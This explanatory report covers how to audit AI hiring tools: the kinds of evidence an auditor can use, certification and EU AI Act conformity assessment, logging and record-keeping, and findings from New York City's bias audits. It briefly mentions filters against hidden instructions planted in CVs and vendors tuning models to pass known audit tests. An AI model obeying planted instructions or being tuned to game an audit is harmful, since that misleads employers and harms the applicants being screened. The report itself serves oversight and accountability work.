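| Vendor attestation | A signed statement that the model did not change before June | The vendor is willing to assert this and answer for it | The statement is true, or the tool works well with the employer's instructions |
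| Benchmark result | The model's accuracy on a standard set of CVs | The model performed this well on those CVs, and better or worse than others that took the same test | The tool performs equally well on the employer's applicants |
| Live test | 1,000 CVs sent through the employer's portal | The system behaved this way on those inputs at that time | It will behave this way on other inputs or after a change |

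A live test gives the most direct evidence of behaviour. Cen and Alur argue that auditors can definitively attribute the results of their own queries to the AI system, whereas evidence from other forms of access is less conclusive. This holds for the system tested, but the vendor may have replaced it by the following week. Cen and Alur also acknowledge that such tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it follows good practice. Auditors need documents and interviews to assess those.

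Most claims therefore require several kinds of evidence. To support the claim about layout for January to June, the auditor could combine a live test in March with logs of the model version and the vendor's confirmation that this version stayed in use. If the logs record only the model's brand name, the auditor has to rely on the vendor's word for the other five months.

Safeguards and automated explanations are weaker evidence of compliance than they appear. If the vendor adds a filter against hidden instructions, an auditor still needs evidence that it works. Practitioners told Owotogbe and colleagues that audits should test such measures under different conditions and look for side effects. Automated explanations of a model's output, such as a display of the words in a CV that influenced the score, can be unstable or misleading. An auditor can use them to decide what to test next, but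 should not accept them as proof of why the tool rejected someone.

### Certificates for management systems

A vendor may offer a certificate to reassure many customers at once. The best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections an organisation uses to govern its AI. An outside certification body examines the management system and issues the certificate.

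The organisation decides which of its activities the management system covers. It also selects controls from a list in the standard, adds others if necessary, and justifies its choices in a statement of applicability. Auditors may therefore have examined quite different things at two certified vendors. A careful customer would ask for the scope and the statement as well as the certificate, and check that they include the product it is buying.

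Suppose the employer itself seeks certification. Its procedures require managers to investigate any impact ratio below 0.80, and the tool's ratio is 0.70. If the managers ignored it, the certifier should object because they broke their own rule. If they investigated it and recorded their reasons for keeping the tool, the employer could still be certified, provided it met the standard's other requirements. The certifier has examined how the employer handles such results, and the certificate does not establish that a ratio of 0.70 is acceptable.

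ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements, including some for auditors' competence, to the general rules for organisations that certify management systems. This should make certificates more reliable evidence about processes. The employer's auditor could reasonably take a vendor's certificate as a sign that the vendor has a procedure for telling customers about model changes, and should then ask to see the notices the vendor sent.

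### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

The EU regulates high-risk AI much as it regulates machinery or toys. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the legal requirements, including that it enable logging. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

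For hiring software, the provider does the assessment itself, under a procedure called internal control. It checks its quality management system against the Act, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that its design process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation. Some biometric systems, such as those for facial recognition, may instead need assessment by a notified body, especially if the provider has not applied harmonised standards. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess conformity. Verma and colleagues overstate the role of notified bodies when they describe them as responsible for evaluating employment systems too.

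The declaration the employer receives may therefore rest entirely on the vendor's own judgement. An auditor should treat it as a vendor attestation and give it somewhat more weight than a sales brochure, because the vendor can face penalties if the declaration is false. It also describes the tool as the vendor designed it, so the vendor may not have examined the employer's page of scoring instructions or cut-off of 70.

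Harmonised standards should give this self-assessment more substance. These are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. In Cen and Alur's terms, compliance becomes the null hypothesis, and anyone who disputes it has to produce evidence against it.

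Most of the AI Act's harmonised standards were still in development in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated that month. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026, on quality management systems, which concern how an AI provider organises its work. Providers still have no harmonised standard on robustness or accuracy. ISO/IEC 42001 does not replace the missing standards, because certification to this international standard carries no presumption of conformity with the Act.

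The delay was one reason the EU postponed the rules themselves. The amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment according to the National Law Review, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of 2 August 2026. High-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

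| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Commission requests the standards | May 2023 |
| First deadline for the standards, missed | April 2025 |
| Extended deadline, also missed | August 2025 |
| AI Omnibus enters into force | 27 July 2026 |
| First harmonised standard published | October 2026 |
| Rules apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules apply to high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

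An employer that commissions an audit against the Act today is therefore preparing for duties that will bind its vendor in a year, and the auditor has to supply most of the metrics and thresholds. For general-purpose models, such as the one the vendor may have built its tool on, the Commission had not even requested standards as of October 2026. It points developers to a code of practice, which it presents as a comparable compliance tool, but European Parliament Research notes that only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity.

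Whoever writes the standards will in effect decide what "appropriate" means. Lam and colleagues warn that companies may try to shape auditing standards to suit themselves. Outsiders can judge whether that is happening only if they can follow the drafting. On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the drafting more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

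### Fixed tests or open criteria

Standards can prescribe a particular test or leave providers and auditors to choose and justify one. New York City, for example, prescribed the metric for its bias audits of hiring tools.

Fixed tests make results comparable. An employer can't easily compare two vendors if one reports accuracy on blurred scans and the other reports average score changes after rewording. Lam and colleagues observe that little prevents auditors from making their audits easy to pass, and that companies can shop around for a favourable opinion. Auditors competing for clients have fewer ways to be lenient if the law fixes the test, the sample size and the threshold. Cen and Alur point out that auditors can save money by applying one standard set of queries to many algorithms, and by continuing to use it when a developer changes how it trains a model.

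AI systems differ too much for one test to suit them all. Testing with noise, blur and fog makes sense for a system that recognises road signs but not for one that reads CVs. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that even within one field, a tool's default settings may not match the conditions that the claim covers. Of the practitioners they surveyed, 83% agreed with the requirement for standardised metrics, but 11% disagreed, a higher share than for any of the other 42 requirements. Several practitioners wanted common terms and metrics but not identical tools or methods for every system, and one warned against overburdening low-risk systems.

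Developers can game both approaches. If they know the exact test, they can tune a model to pass it without improving the model elsewhere. The vendor could train its tool to handle the four layouts in the standard but not a fifth. Open criteria make that harder, because the developer can't be sure what an auditor will try. But if the vendor chooses the test, it can run ten and report only the one its tool passed. Open criteria protect against gaming only if the auditor chooses the test, or at least sees every test the vendor ran.

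Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that standards fix the terminology, how to define a claim, the minimum evidence, the auditor's competence and what a report must disclose about access. Methods and thresholds would vary with the system and its risks, and the auditor would have to justify them. This would make audit reports much easier to read side by side, but an employer still couldn't rank two vendors whose auditors had justified different tests. For common uses such as CV screening, it would probably be worth adding a small fixed test to the tailored ones. The metric and threshold could be public, while a neutral body kept the test CVs secret and replaced them regularly.

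### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues have made the most detailed proposal for assurance without a prescribed technical test. In their "criterion audit", an independent auditor checks a system against a public list of criteria to determine whether it meets the requirements of a law or standard. Each criterion is an observable condition, and the system complies only if it satisfies all of them. The evidence available during the audit must be sufficient for the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion on each criterion.

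Their procedure uses indirect verification, so the auditor works mainly from the company's own tests and documents. The auditor learns how the system works through a questionnaire or interviews, forms an initial opinion on each criterion, and then verifies the documents. After the company has had a chance to correct factual errors, the auditor publishes a report with the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The final step is a certificate showing whether the system passed or failed.

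One criterion might require the employer to define which outcome counts as success, such as the share of applicants who score 70 or the share whom recruiters invite to interview, and to justify its choice. Leaving this choice to the employer makes the method adaptable, but an auditor who knows both statistics and hiring has to judge whether the employer's reasons are good enough. Publishing the criteria lets outsiders see which requirements the auditor applied. They often can't do this now because confidentiality agreements keep both methods and results private.

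Relying on auditors' judgement brings back some of the vagueness that the criteria were supposed to remove. Under one of Lam and colleagues' criteria for hiring tools, a risk assessment "shall demonstrate appropriate evaluation of relevant risks". Two auditors could disagree about "appropriate" and "relevant" just as they could about "robust". More detailed sub-criteria narrow the disagreement, but the proposal still depends on trained auditors, and Lam and colleagues concede that most training currently happens on the job.

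Lam and colleagues also acknowledge that the criteria can be only as good as the law behind them. If the law is too narrow, the audit becomes a checklist, and if it is too broad, companies can pass without changing anything. Companies could also study the public criteria and prepare documents to match, although Lam and colleagues do not consider this an immediate concern. They may underestimate the risk, since an audit that starts from the company's own documents is especially vulnerable to this.

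Their framework also assumes institutions that hardly exist for AI, including bodies that accredit auditors, approve criteria and punish poor work. Such bodies supervise financial auditors. Without them, a company that fails a criterion audit can look for a more lenient auditor.

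## What records can an organisation produce about the AI it uses?

Every auditor, strict or lenient, depends on the records an organisation kept at the time. Suppose an auditor picks one applicant whom the imaginary employer rejected three weeks ago. The screening tool gave her 62, below the cut-off of 70, and the employer's software emailed her a rejection. To explain the rejection, the employer has to show which system scored her, how staff had configured it, what its inputs and outputs were, and what any person did. It also has to give the auditor some reason to trust these records.

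An organisation's records about the AI it uses are likely to have gaps. Verma and colleagues list incomplete documentation and poor logging among the main obstacles to auditing AI, and report that developers often see documentation as optional and too slow for a fast-moving industry.

### The inventory

The auditor starts with the employer's AI inventory, a list of the AI systems it uses. A good entry for the screening tool would give its owner, vendor and purpose, the data it receives and the actions it can take. Without an entry, the auditor may never learn that the tool exists.

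Many inventories depend on departments to report what they use. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* covers a follow-up audit of New York City by the New York State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, published on 27 August 2026. He found that the city relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, that some risk assessments are voluntary, and that the city still has no complete inventory. Smart Cities Dive adds that the city had only partially carried out each of the three recommendations from 2023 and that there was still no agreed definition of AI. The city replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That is progress, but it does not show that the inventory is complete.

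New York State's inventory of its own AI shows that self-reporting can miss systems in use. Zou (2026) found in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported any AI, and they listed 19 programs in total. The Department of Motor Vehicles listed tools for checking documents and translating forms, but not the facial recognition it has used since 2010. Two agencies use Dataminr, a threat-monitoring service, but the inventory lists it under only one.

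Some of these gaps may be lawful. The state asked only about AI that directly affects the public, and agencies could ask to withhold entries for privacy or safety reasons. Nobody has disclosed how many asked, so a reader can't tell whether a missing system was exempt or forgotten. The employer would also have to decide which systems count. Its staff might list the screening tool but leave out the software that converts CVs to text, or the chatbot one recruiter uses to compare candidates.

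An auditor who samples from an incomplete list learns nothing about the systems missing from it. Suppose the employer lists 60 AI systems, 3 of which have serious faults, and uses another 20 that nobody reported, 10 of which have serious faults. The true rate is 13 in 80, or about 16%. Even an auditor who examined all 60 listed systems without error would report 5%, because the other 20 could not be selected. The unreported systems may well be worse than average, since a tool missing from the inventory probably didn't go through the approval process either.

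To test whether the inventory is complete, the auditor has to start from other records. Invoices, network traffic and staff login records can each reveal AI services, which the auditor can then look for in the inventory. Starting from the inventory and looking for each listed system shows only that those systems exist. Gartner advises internal auditors to assess whether the inventory is complete and reliable, and to build their own supplementary view if necessary.

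### The record of one rejection

Once the auditor has found the tool, they need to know exactly which version of the model scored the applicant. A product name in the log is not enough, because the vendor can point that name to a new version at any time. The employer should store the version identifier with every score, if the vendor supplies one.

The auditor also needs the scoring instructions, the cut-off and any setting that controls how much the model's answers vary, all as they stood that day. An employer that keeps the instructions in a shared document and overwrites them each time they change has only the current version.

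The record of the input should include the exact text the model received. Conversion software extracted some of that text from the applicant's PDF, and the rest was a job description that someone may since have edited. If the software scrambled her two-column CV, an auditor could see the error only in the extracted text. The record of the output should include the full response and any failed or repeated requests. Software often resends a request that times out, so the vendor's model might have returned 71 the first time and 62 the second, with only the 62 saved in the applicant's file.

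An organisation can easily misdescribe a person's part in a decision made with AI. If hiring software automatically rejects every applicant who scores below 70, no recruiter reviews those applications. The log's "reviewer" field may then be blank, but it could also be blank because a recruiter reviewed the application, agreed with the rejection and recorded nothing. The log should state that the rejection was automatic, and a separate record should show who approved the cut-off and when.

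When a recruiter does take part, ordinary logs capture little of what she did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors miss failures in delegation and oversight. For an applicant who scored 74, the log might show that a recruiter clicked "reject" at 11:02, but not whether she had opened the CV or knew that she could disagree with the summary. The paper concludes that such logs are not enough to comply with the AI Act. That conclusion is open to dispute because the Act doesn't specify what most logs must contain, but such logs would still give an employer little evidence that its recruiters exercise judgement, if it claims they do.

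### Showing that the log is complete and unaltered

The employer wrote the log, stores it and has an interest in what it contains. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission community site, phrases an outsider's question as "can I believe this one without believing you." If the employer's administrators can edit the database holding the log, an auditor who doesn't already trust the employer has little reason to believe it.

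One remedy is to link the entries with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data, and any change to the data produces a different fingerprint. If each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, anyone who alters the score of 62 has to recompute the fingerprints in every later entry to hide the change. An administrator could still rebuild the whole chain, so the employer should send the latest fingerprint to an outside party every day. The auditor can then check the chain against fingerprints that the employer doesn't control.

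An auditor cannot use hashes to detect an event that the software never logged, so they need an independent count. At 20,000 applications a year and the pass rates in the earlier example, the employer would reject about 254 people a week. If the email system sent 254 rejections in a week and the log has 247 scores below 70, the employer has seven rejections to explain. The auditor can also compare the log with the vendor's bill, which may count requests.

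### In-house systems, vendors and public tools

How much of this the employer can produce depends on who runs the model. According to Gartner, an organisation that builds its own AI system takes full responsibility for it, while one that customises a vendor's product has limited visibility into the underlying model. An organisation that uses publicly available tools has little control over how staff use them or when the tools change.

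| Who runs the system | Records the employer could produce | Records it would probably lack |
|---|---|---|
| The employer, in-house | Model, code, settings and full logs, if staff kept them | Training data, if staff started from a model that another company trained |
| A vendor, with customisation | Its own instructions, the text it sent, the scores it received and the cut-off | The vendor's standing instructions, the model itself and independent proof of the version |
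| A public chatbot provider | Perhaps a recruiter's account history | Settings, version and a full list of the occasions on which staff used it |

In-house systems are the easiest to audit in principle, though staff may have deleted old versions to save space. At the other extreme, a recruiter might have pasted the applicant's CV into a public chatbot from a personal account. The employer would then have no record to give the auditor, and might not know that the recruiter had used a chatbot.

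When an employer uses a vendor's system, the contract largely determines what records the employer can obtain. It can require the vendor to return a version identifier with each score, give notice before changing the model, keep its logs for a fixed period and hand them over on request. It can also give the employer's auditor the right to examine the vendor. A certificate adds some assurance that the vendor has procedures for doing this. Neither the contract terms nor the certificate lets the employer see the model's parameters, its training data or the instructions the vendor added on the day in question. The vendor's promise to give notice of changes is also not evidence that it made none, although it is liable if it breaks that promise.

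Vendors have reasons to withhold further information. KPMG's *6 key challenges of auditing AI* (2025) notes that companies hesitate to share proprietary models and data with auditors, and recommends that they give auditors a built-in way to send queries instead. This would help an auditor examine how the tool behaves now, but the auditor would still need a log to recover a score from three weeks ago.

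### Why running the decision again may not reproduce it

An auditor could check a score by running the applicant's CV through the tool again, but the new score may differ. If the tool uses a language model, this is mainly because the model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software then chooses among them partly at random. Vendors may let customers reduce this randomness, but small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the choice when options are almost equally likely. KPMG attributes such variation to AI systems that continuously learn from new data. Some systems do, but a language model's parameters usually stay fixed between versions.

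Suppose the tool scores this applicant below 70 on 95% of runs and at 70 or above on the other 5%. A single re-run that returns 72 would not show that the log is false. A hundred re-runs would be more informative. If all of them returned 70 or above, the auditor should suspect that something had changed or the record was wrong, because even a tool that scored her below 70 on 3% of runs would produce that result only about one time in twenty. The variation may also be worth reporting as a finding, since a few applicants like her would pass or fail by luck.

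Repeated runs are useful only if the auditor can restore the original conditions. The vendor may have replaced the model and withdrawn the old version, which the employer can't restore. Someone may have edited the instructions or the job description. If the tool looks up earlier applications, her record may now contain the rejection, which could affect the new score.

An auditor can still reproduce parts of the decision. The rule that sends a rejection email to anyone scoring below 70 is ordinary software, so the auditor can confirm that a score of 62 should have triggered the email. The employer can therefore prove that it applied its cut-off correctly, even if it cannot show why the score was 62.

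### The model's stated reasons

The tool also returned a summary, which might give "limited recent experience" as the applicant's main weakness. This may not be the reason for the score, because the model generated the summary in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that it describes the computation that produced the 62. If the model generated the score first, the summary cannot have influenced it. If it generated the summary first, the words may have affected the score, but so may features of the CV that the summary doesn't mention.

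Asking the model today why it gave her 62 would produce worse evidence, because it has no access to the earlier computation and would generate a plausible explanation from whatever text the employer supplied. If the applicant had taken a two-year career break, "limited recent experience" could be a fair description of her CV, a euphemism for a penalty on career breaks, or unconnected with the score. The auditor could run the CV many times with and without the break and compare the scores, but this would test the current tool, which may have changed since it scored her.

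The employer should still keep the summary, because recruiters act on such summaries and an auditor may need to know what the recruiters read. An audit can proceed without a reliable explanation. Verma and colleagues define auditability as the capacity for independent evaluation, whether or not the system is explainable.

### Agents that act across several systems

Suppose the employer replaces its screening tool with an AI agent that reads applications, looks up earlier ones, asks applicants for missing documents and sends the rejections. One rejection may involve the vendor's model, the recruitment database, a document service and the email system. Each keeps its own log, perhaps with different names for the same applicant and timestamps that differ by a few seconds. Unless the systems log every step under a shared identifier, the auditor has to guess the sequence.

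If an AI agent sends a rejection email using a recruiter's login, the email system will record the recruiter as the sender, even if she wasn't working at the time. If the agent has its own account, the record will correctly name the agent but omit the recruiter, so an auditor can't see who it was acting for. The log should identify both, and record who granted the agent permission, which actions the permission covered and when it expired. If the agent passes part of its task to another agent, it should also pass on the reference to that permission.

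Even a good record of permissions may not settle who authorised a particular act. For example, a manager might allow the agent to reject applicants who score below 70, and the agent might then reject someone with 74 because it mistook a missing document for a withdrawal. The manager did not authorise that rejection, but an auditor can establish this only if the employer recorded the limits of the permission as well as the fact that the manager granted it.

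In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a framework for examining banks' use of AI, which it now calls "super intelligence". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says a bank may document what an agent is for, who or what may invoke it, which data and systems it can reach, which actions it can take and when a human must step in. The bank's inventory may link these limits to an owner. The framework also distinguishes human approval before an action from active monitoring by someone able to intervene, and the employer's log should keep the two separate.

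The framework creates no enforceable requirements, so the word "may" is important, but it offers a sensible way to decide which agents need the fullest records. OCC (2026) notes that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. By that reasoning, the employer should log an agent that sends rejections in more detail than one that drafts job advertisements, even if the second uses a much more powerful model.

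### Logging duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet require employers in the EU to keep logs. Article 12 will require high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. It takes effect with the other postponed high-risk rules, on 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

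Article 12 covers how the provider must design the system, and separate articles cover keeping the logs. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) also sets a six-month minimum for deployers. The employer or vendor that holds the log is therefore the one that has to keep it.

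The Act requires a degree of traceability appropriate to a system's purpose but, as the appliedAI Institute points out, does not specify which data most systems must log. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* wrongly presents a list of minimum log contents, including the start and end of each use and the people involved in oversight, as applying to all high-risk systems. The list applies only to remote biometric identification systems, as The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.12* explains.

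An employer could therefore keep a log for six months and still be unable to explain the rejection. The log might contain a time, an applicant number and a score, but not the model version or instructions. Someone would then have to decide whether that was "appropriate" traceability, and auditors have the same difficulty with "appropriate" robustness. Six months may also be too short if an applicant complains later or an auditor wants to compare one year with the next.

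### How banks keep track of their models

Banks have kept records of this kind for much longer, because they rely on statistical models to set credit limits, detect fraud and estimate losses. US regulators issued guidance on managing the risks of such models in 2011 (SR 11-7). The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued its replacement, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, on 17 April 2026.

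The new guidance retains the main practices. Banks commonly keep an inventory with enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all their models together. They validate a model, generally before first use, by examining its design and comparing its outputs with what later happened. They then monitor whether it still works as customers, products and markets change. People with enough expertise, independence and standing to force changes should challenge the model throughout. Internal auditors check whether the bank validates its models rigorously, but do not repeat the validation themselves.

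For the employer, this would mean that someone outside the recruitment department tested the tool before it scored any applicants, recorded its limitations and set a level of performance that would trigger a review. The auditor could then examine a file instead of reconstructing the tool's history from one rejection.

The comparison with real outcomes works less well for the employer than for a bank. A bank can check which borrowers repaid, although it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The employer has this problem on a larger scale, because it rejects about two-thirds of applicants on their scores alone and never learns how they would have performed. The quality of a hire is also harder to measure than a missed payment.

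The guidance acknowledges that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology for a vendor's model that it would have for its own. Under the guidance, sound practice still includes understanding the model's design and development data, monitoring its results and documenting any customisation. The guidance largely leaves it to the bank and its contract to settle how the bank should understand data that the vendor withholds.

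The guidance also has limited reach. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, sets no enforceable standards, and excludes generative and agentic AI. It therefore covers a bank's conventional credit-scoring model but not a language model that reads CVs. Protiviti (2026) reports that regulators have promised a request for information on the excluded systems. In the meantime, the OCC's November framework addresses them for national banks, and the state regulators' umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers for its own examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

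### The costs of fuller logs

Storage is cheap for an employer with 20,000 applicants a year, but the contents of the log are sensitive. CVs contain addresses and work histories, and sometimes reveal illness, religion or trade union membership. If the employer kept every input for six months, it would hold about 10,000 CVs at any time, or about 40,000 if it kept them for two years. A thief who copied the log would get all of them. Recording how long each recruiter spent on each summary would also be surveillance of staff, which a works council might reasonably oppose.

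Data protection law can require an organisation to delete records that an auditor would want it to keep, and Article 19 explicitly allows that law to change how long providers keep logs. In its framework, the OCC asks banks to consider the data that AI systems create, such as prompts, outputs and logs, as well as the data they receive. If an employer deletes an applicant's file on schedule but leaves her whole CV in the screening log, it still holds her personal data.

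Less admirably, companies may log little because a detailed record can help an applicant sue. But an employer that logs little also cannot defend a sound decision.

A reasonable compromise is to keep different records for different periods. The employer could keep the full CV text and summary for six months under restricted access, then delete them and keep only the score, the model version, the instructions, the cut-off and a hash of the text. If the applicant complained a year later and supplied the same CV, the auditor could convert it to text with the original software and check that the hash matched. This check works only if the applicant still has the exact file and the employer still has the software. The employer would also need to decide before deletion which statistics it will want later, because it cannot compare the pass rates of men and women once it has erased every record of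 applicants' sex.

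## What did New York City's compulsory bias audits show?

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, requires some employers to have an independent auditor compare the pass rates of men and women, and of racial groups, and to publish the results. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) note in *Null Compliance* that no other jurisdiction had yet made bias audits of commercial algorithms compulsory.

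### What the law requires

The law covers software based on machine learning, statistics or AI that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's rules are much narrower and count a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

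If the imaginary employer hired in New York City, the law would cover its tool, because the software rejects everyone who scores below 70. If the employer instead sent every application to a recruiter and told her to treat the score as one consideration among several, it could decide that the law did not apply, even if she rejected nearly everyone with a low score.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool, what the tool assesses and how to request an alternative process or an accommodation. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the penalty is $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool on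 250 working days could owe between $125,000 and $374,000.

The law requires the auditor to calculate an impact ratio (a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate) for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. Under the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines of 1978, US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so the imaginary employer's ratio of 0.70 was too low. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

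Local Law 144 does not require a ratio of 0.8 or any other minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it may have to answer for the result under discrimination law, which a different city agency enforces. An auditor can satisfy Local Law 144 with a table of ratios, without the conclusion that audits normally include.

Cen and Alur point out that the rules also do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. The rules do not settle whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring decision, including the recruiter's part in it.

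### Scores above the median

For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor has to compare the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Employers rarely use the median as their cut-off, so this comparison can miss a disparity at the cut-off they do use.

In the earlier example, 40% of men and 28% of women scored 70 or more, a ratio of 0.70. Suppose the median score was 61, and that 52% of men and 48% of women scored above it. An auditor who treated the software as a scoring tool would report a ratio of 0.48 / 0.52 = 0.92. That ratio is correct, but whether an applicant scores above 61 does not affect the outcome of her application.

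Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) made a similar objection in *Local Law 144* before enforcement began. They argued that comparing medians, like comparing average scores in an earlier draft of the rules, misses differences elsewhere in the distribution and so cannot reliably detect bias. They worked for Holistic AI, which later produced about a fifth of the published audit reports using the metric they had criticised.

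### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to find every bias audit published under the law up to early November 2024. The city keeps no public list, so they spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one kind of position as one audit. Employers or auditors had sometimes overwritten an old report by posting a new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy.

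Researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may not be covered by the law, so the gap doesn't show how many companies broke it. Of 25 audit reports from 2023, only 13 had a follow-up report from 2024, though some employers may have stopped using the tool.

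| What Gerchick and colleagues found | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% of audits |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% of audits |
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% of audits |
| No identifiable date on which the employer first used the tool | 86% of audits |
| No identifiable job or position | 62% of audits |
| Real applicants' data ("historical data") | 75% of reports |
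| Test data | 16% of reports |
| Type of data unclear | 9% of reports |

Many audits can include a low ratio even when few ratios are low overall, so the 53% does not mean that half of the tools discriminate. A full audit can include more than 20 ratios, because it covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and their combinations. In the smaller set of 13 reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. If an audit has 20 ratios and each independently has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one will be is about 56%. The ratios in a real audit are not independent, but the calculation shows that the two findings are compatible. Some low ratios will also be due to chance, because selection rates in small groups vary a lot between samples.

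All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. Gerchick and colleagues also looked at each set of comparisons separately and found a ratio below 0.8 in 23% of them. In 41% of those sets, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The others had no clear pattern.

Ratios above 1 should not be possible, because the law compares every group with the most selected one. Some auditors chose the comparison group differently, for example by considering only groups that made up more than 2% of applicants. If a very small group had a selection rate of 60% and the highest rate among the larger groups was 50%, the small group's ratio would be 1.2. Setting a metric in law was supposed to make results comparable, but auditors used different denominators.

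The law also lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, object that this excludes groups the law is meant to protect, including Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. They work for Eticas.ai, which sells software for these audits. Auditors justify the exclusions by saying that such groups are too small for meaningful statistics. That is reasonable for an employer with 500 applicants, where 2% is ten people, but it makes little sense for a vendor with a million applications, who could leave out a group of 19,000. A minimum number of people would be a better threshold than a percentage.

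### Invented, pooled and repeated data

Auditors may use test data when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. In some of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues read, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores don't depend on an applicant's group, so this method would give ratios close to 1 for any tool, even a badly biased one. In another case, the test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

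Historical data may also reveal little about the employer that publishes the audit, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Readers often cannot tell how much of the data, if any, came from that employer. Employers also set different thresholds. The imaginary employer could post an audit based on other companies' applicants, none of whom were scored using its instructions or judged against its threshold of 70.

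Some employers posted audit results that were partly identical. Gerchick and colleagues call these "silent duplicates" because the reports did not disclose the repetition. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all published audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seem to include results from the same analyses. DCI Consulting Group conducted every audit in which the researchers found duplicates. The employers may have lawfully pooled their data, but the researchers could not confirm this in every case.

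Pooling employers' data can hide discrimination completely. Suppose one employer selects 60% of men and 40% of women, and another of the same size selects 40% of men and 60% of women. Each has an impact ratio of 0.67, but in the pooled data both sexes have a selection rate of 50% and the ratio is 1.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found a less extreme version of this in real data. The researchers obtained data on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from pymetrics, a vendor whose software assesses applicants by how they play online games. Across all employers, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers also examined each position separately, counting an adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. By that test,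 10.62% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications.

These applications date from 2018 to 2022, before the city began to enforce its law, and software that assesses games may behave differently from software that reads CVs. Race was also missing for about 60% of applicants, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected positions. Even so, the city's guidance gives an example of a pooled audit that appears to merge all the employers' data. An auditor who followed it could have reported only the 0.90.

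### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Most audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several excluded far more applicants for this reason than they included. Auditors must state how many people they excluded, but they do not have to estimate how excluding them could affect the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues estimated this effect by calculating the highest and lowest values each ratio could take.

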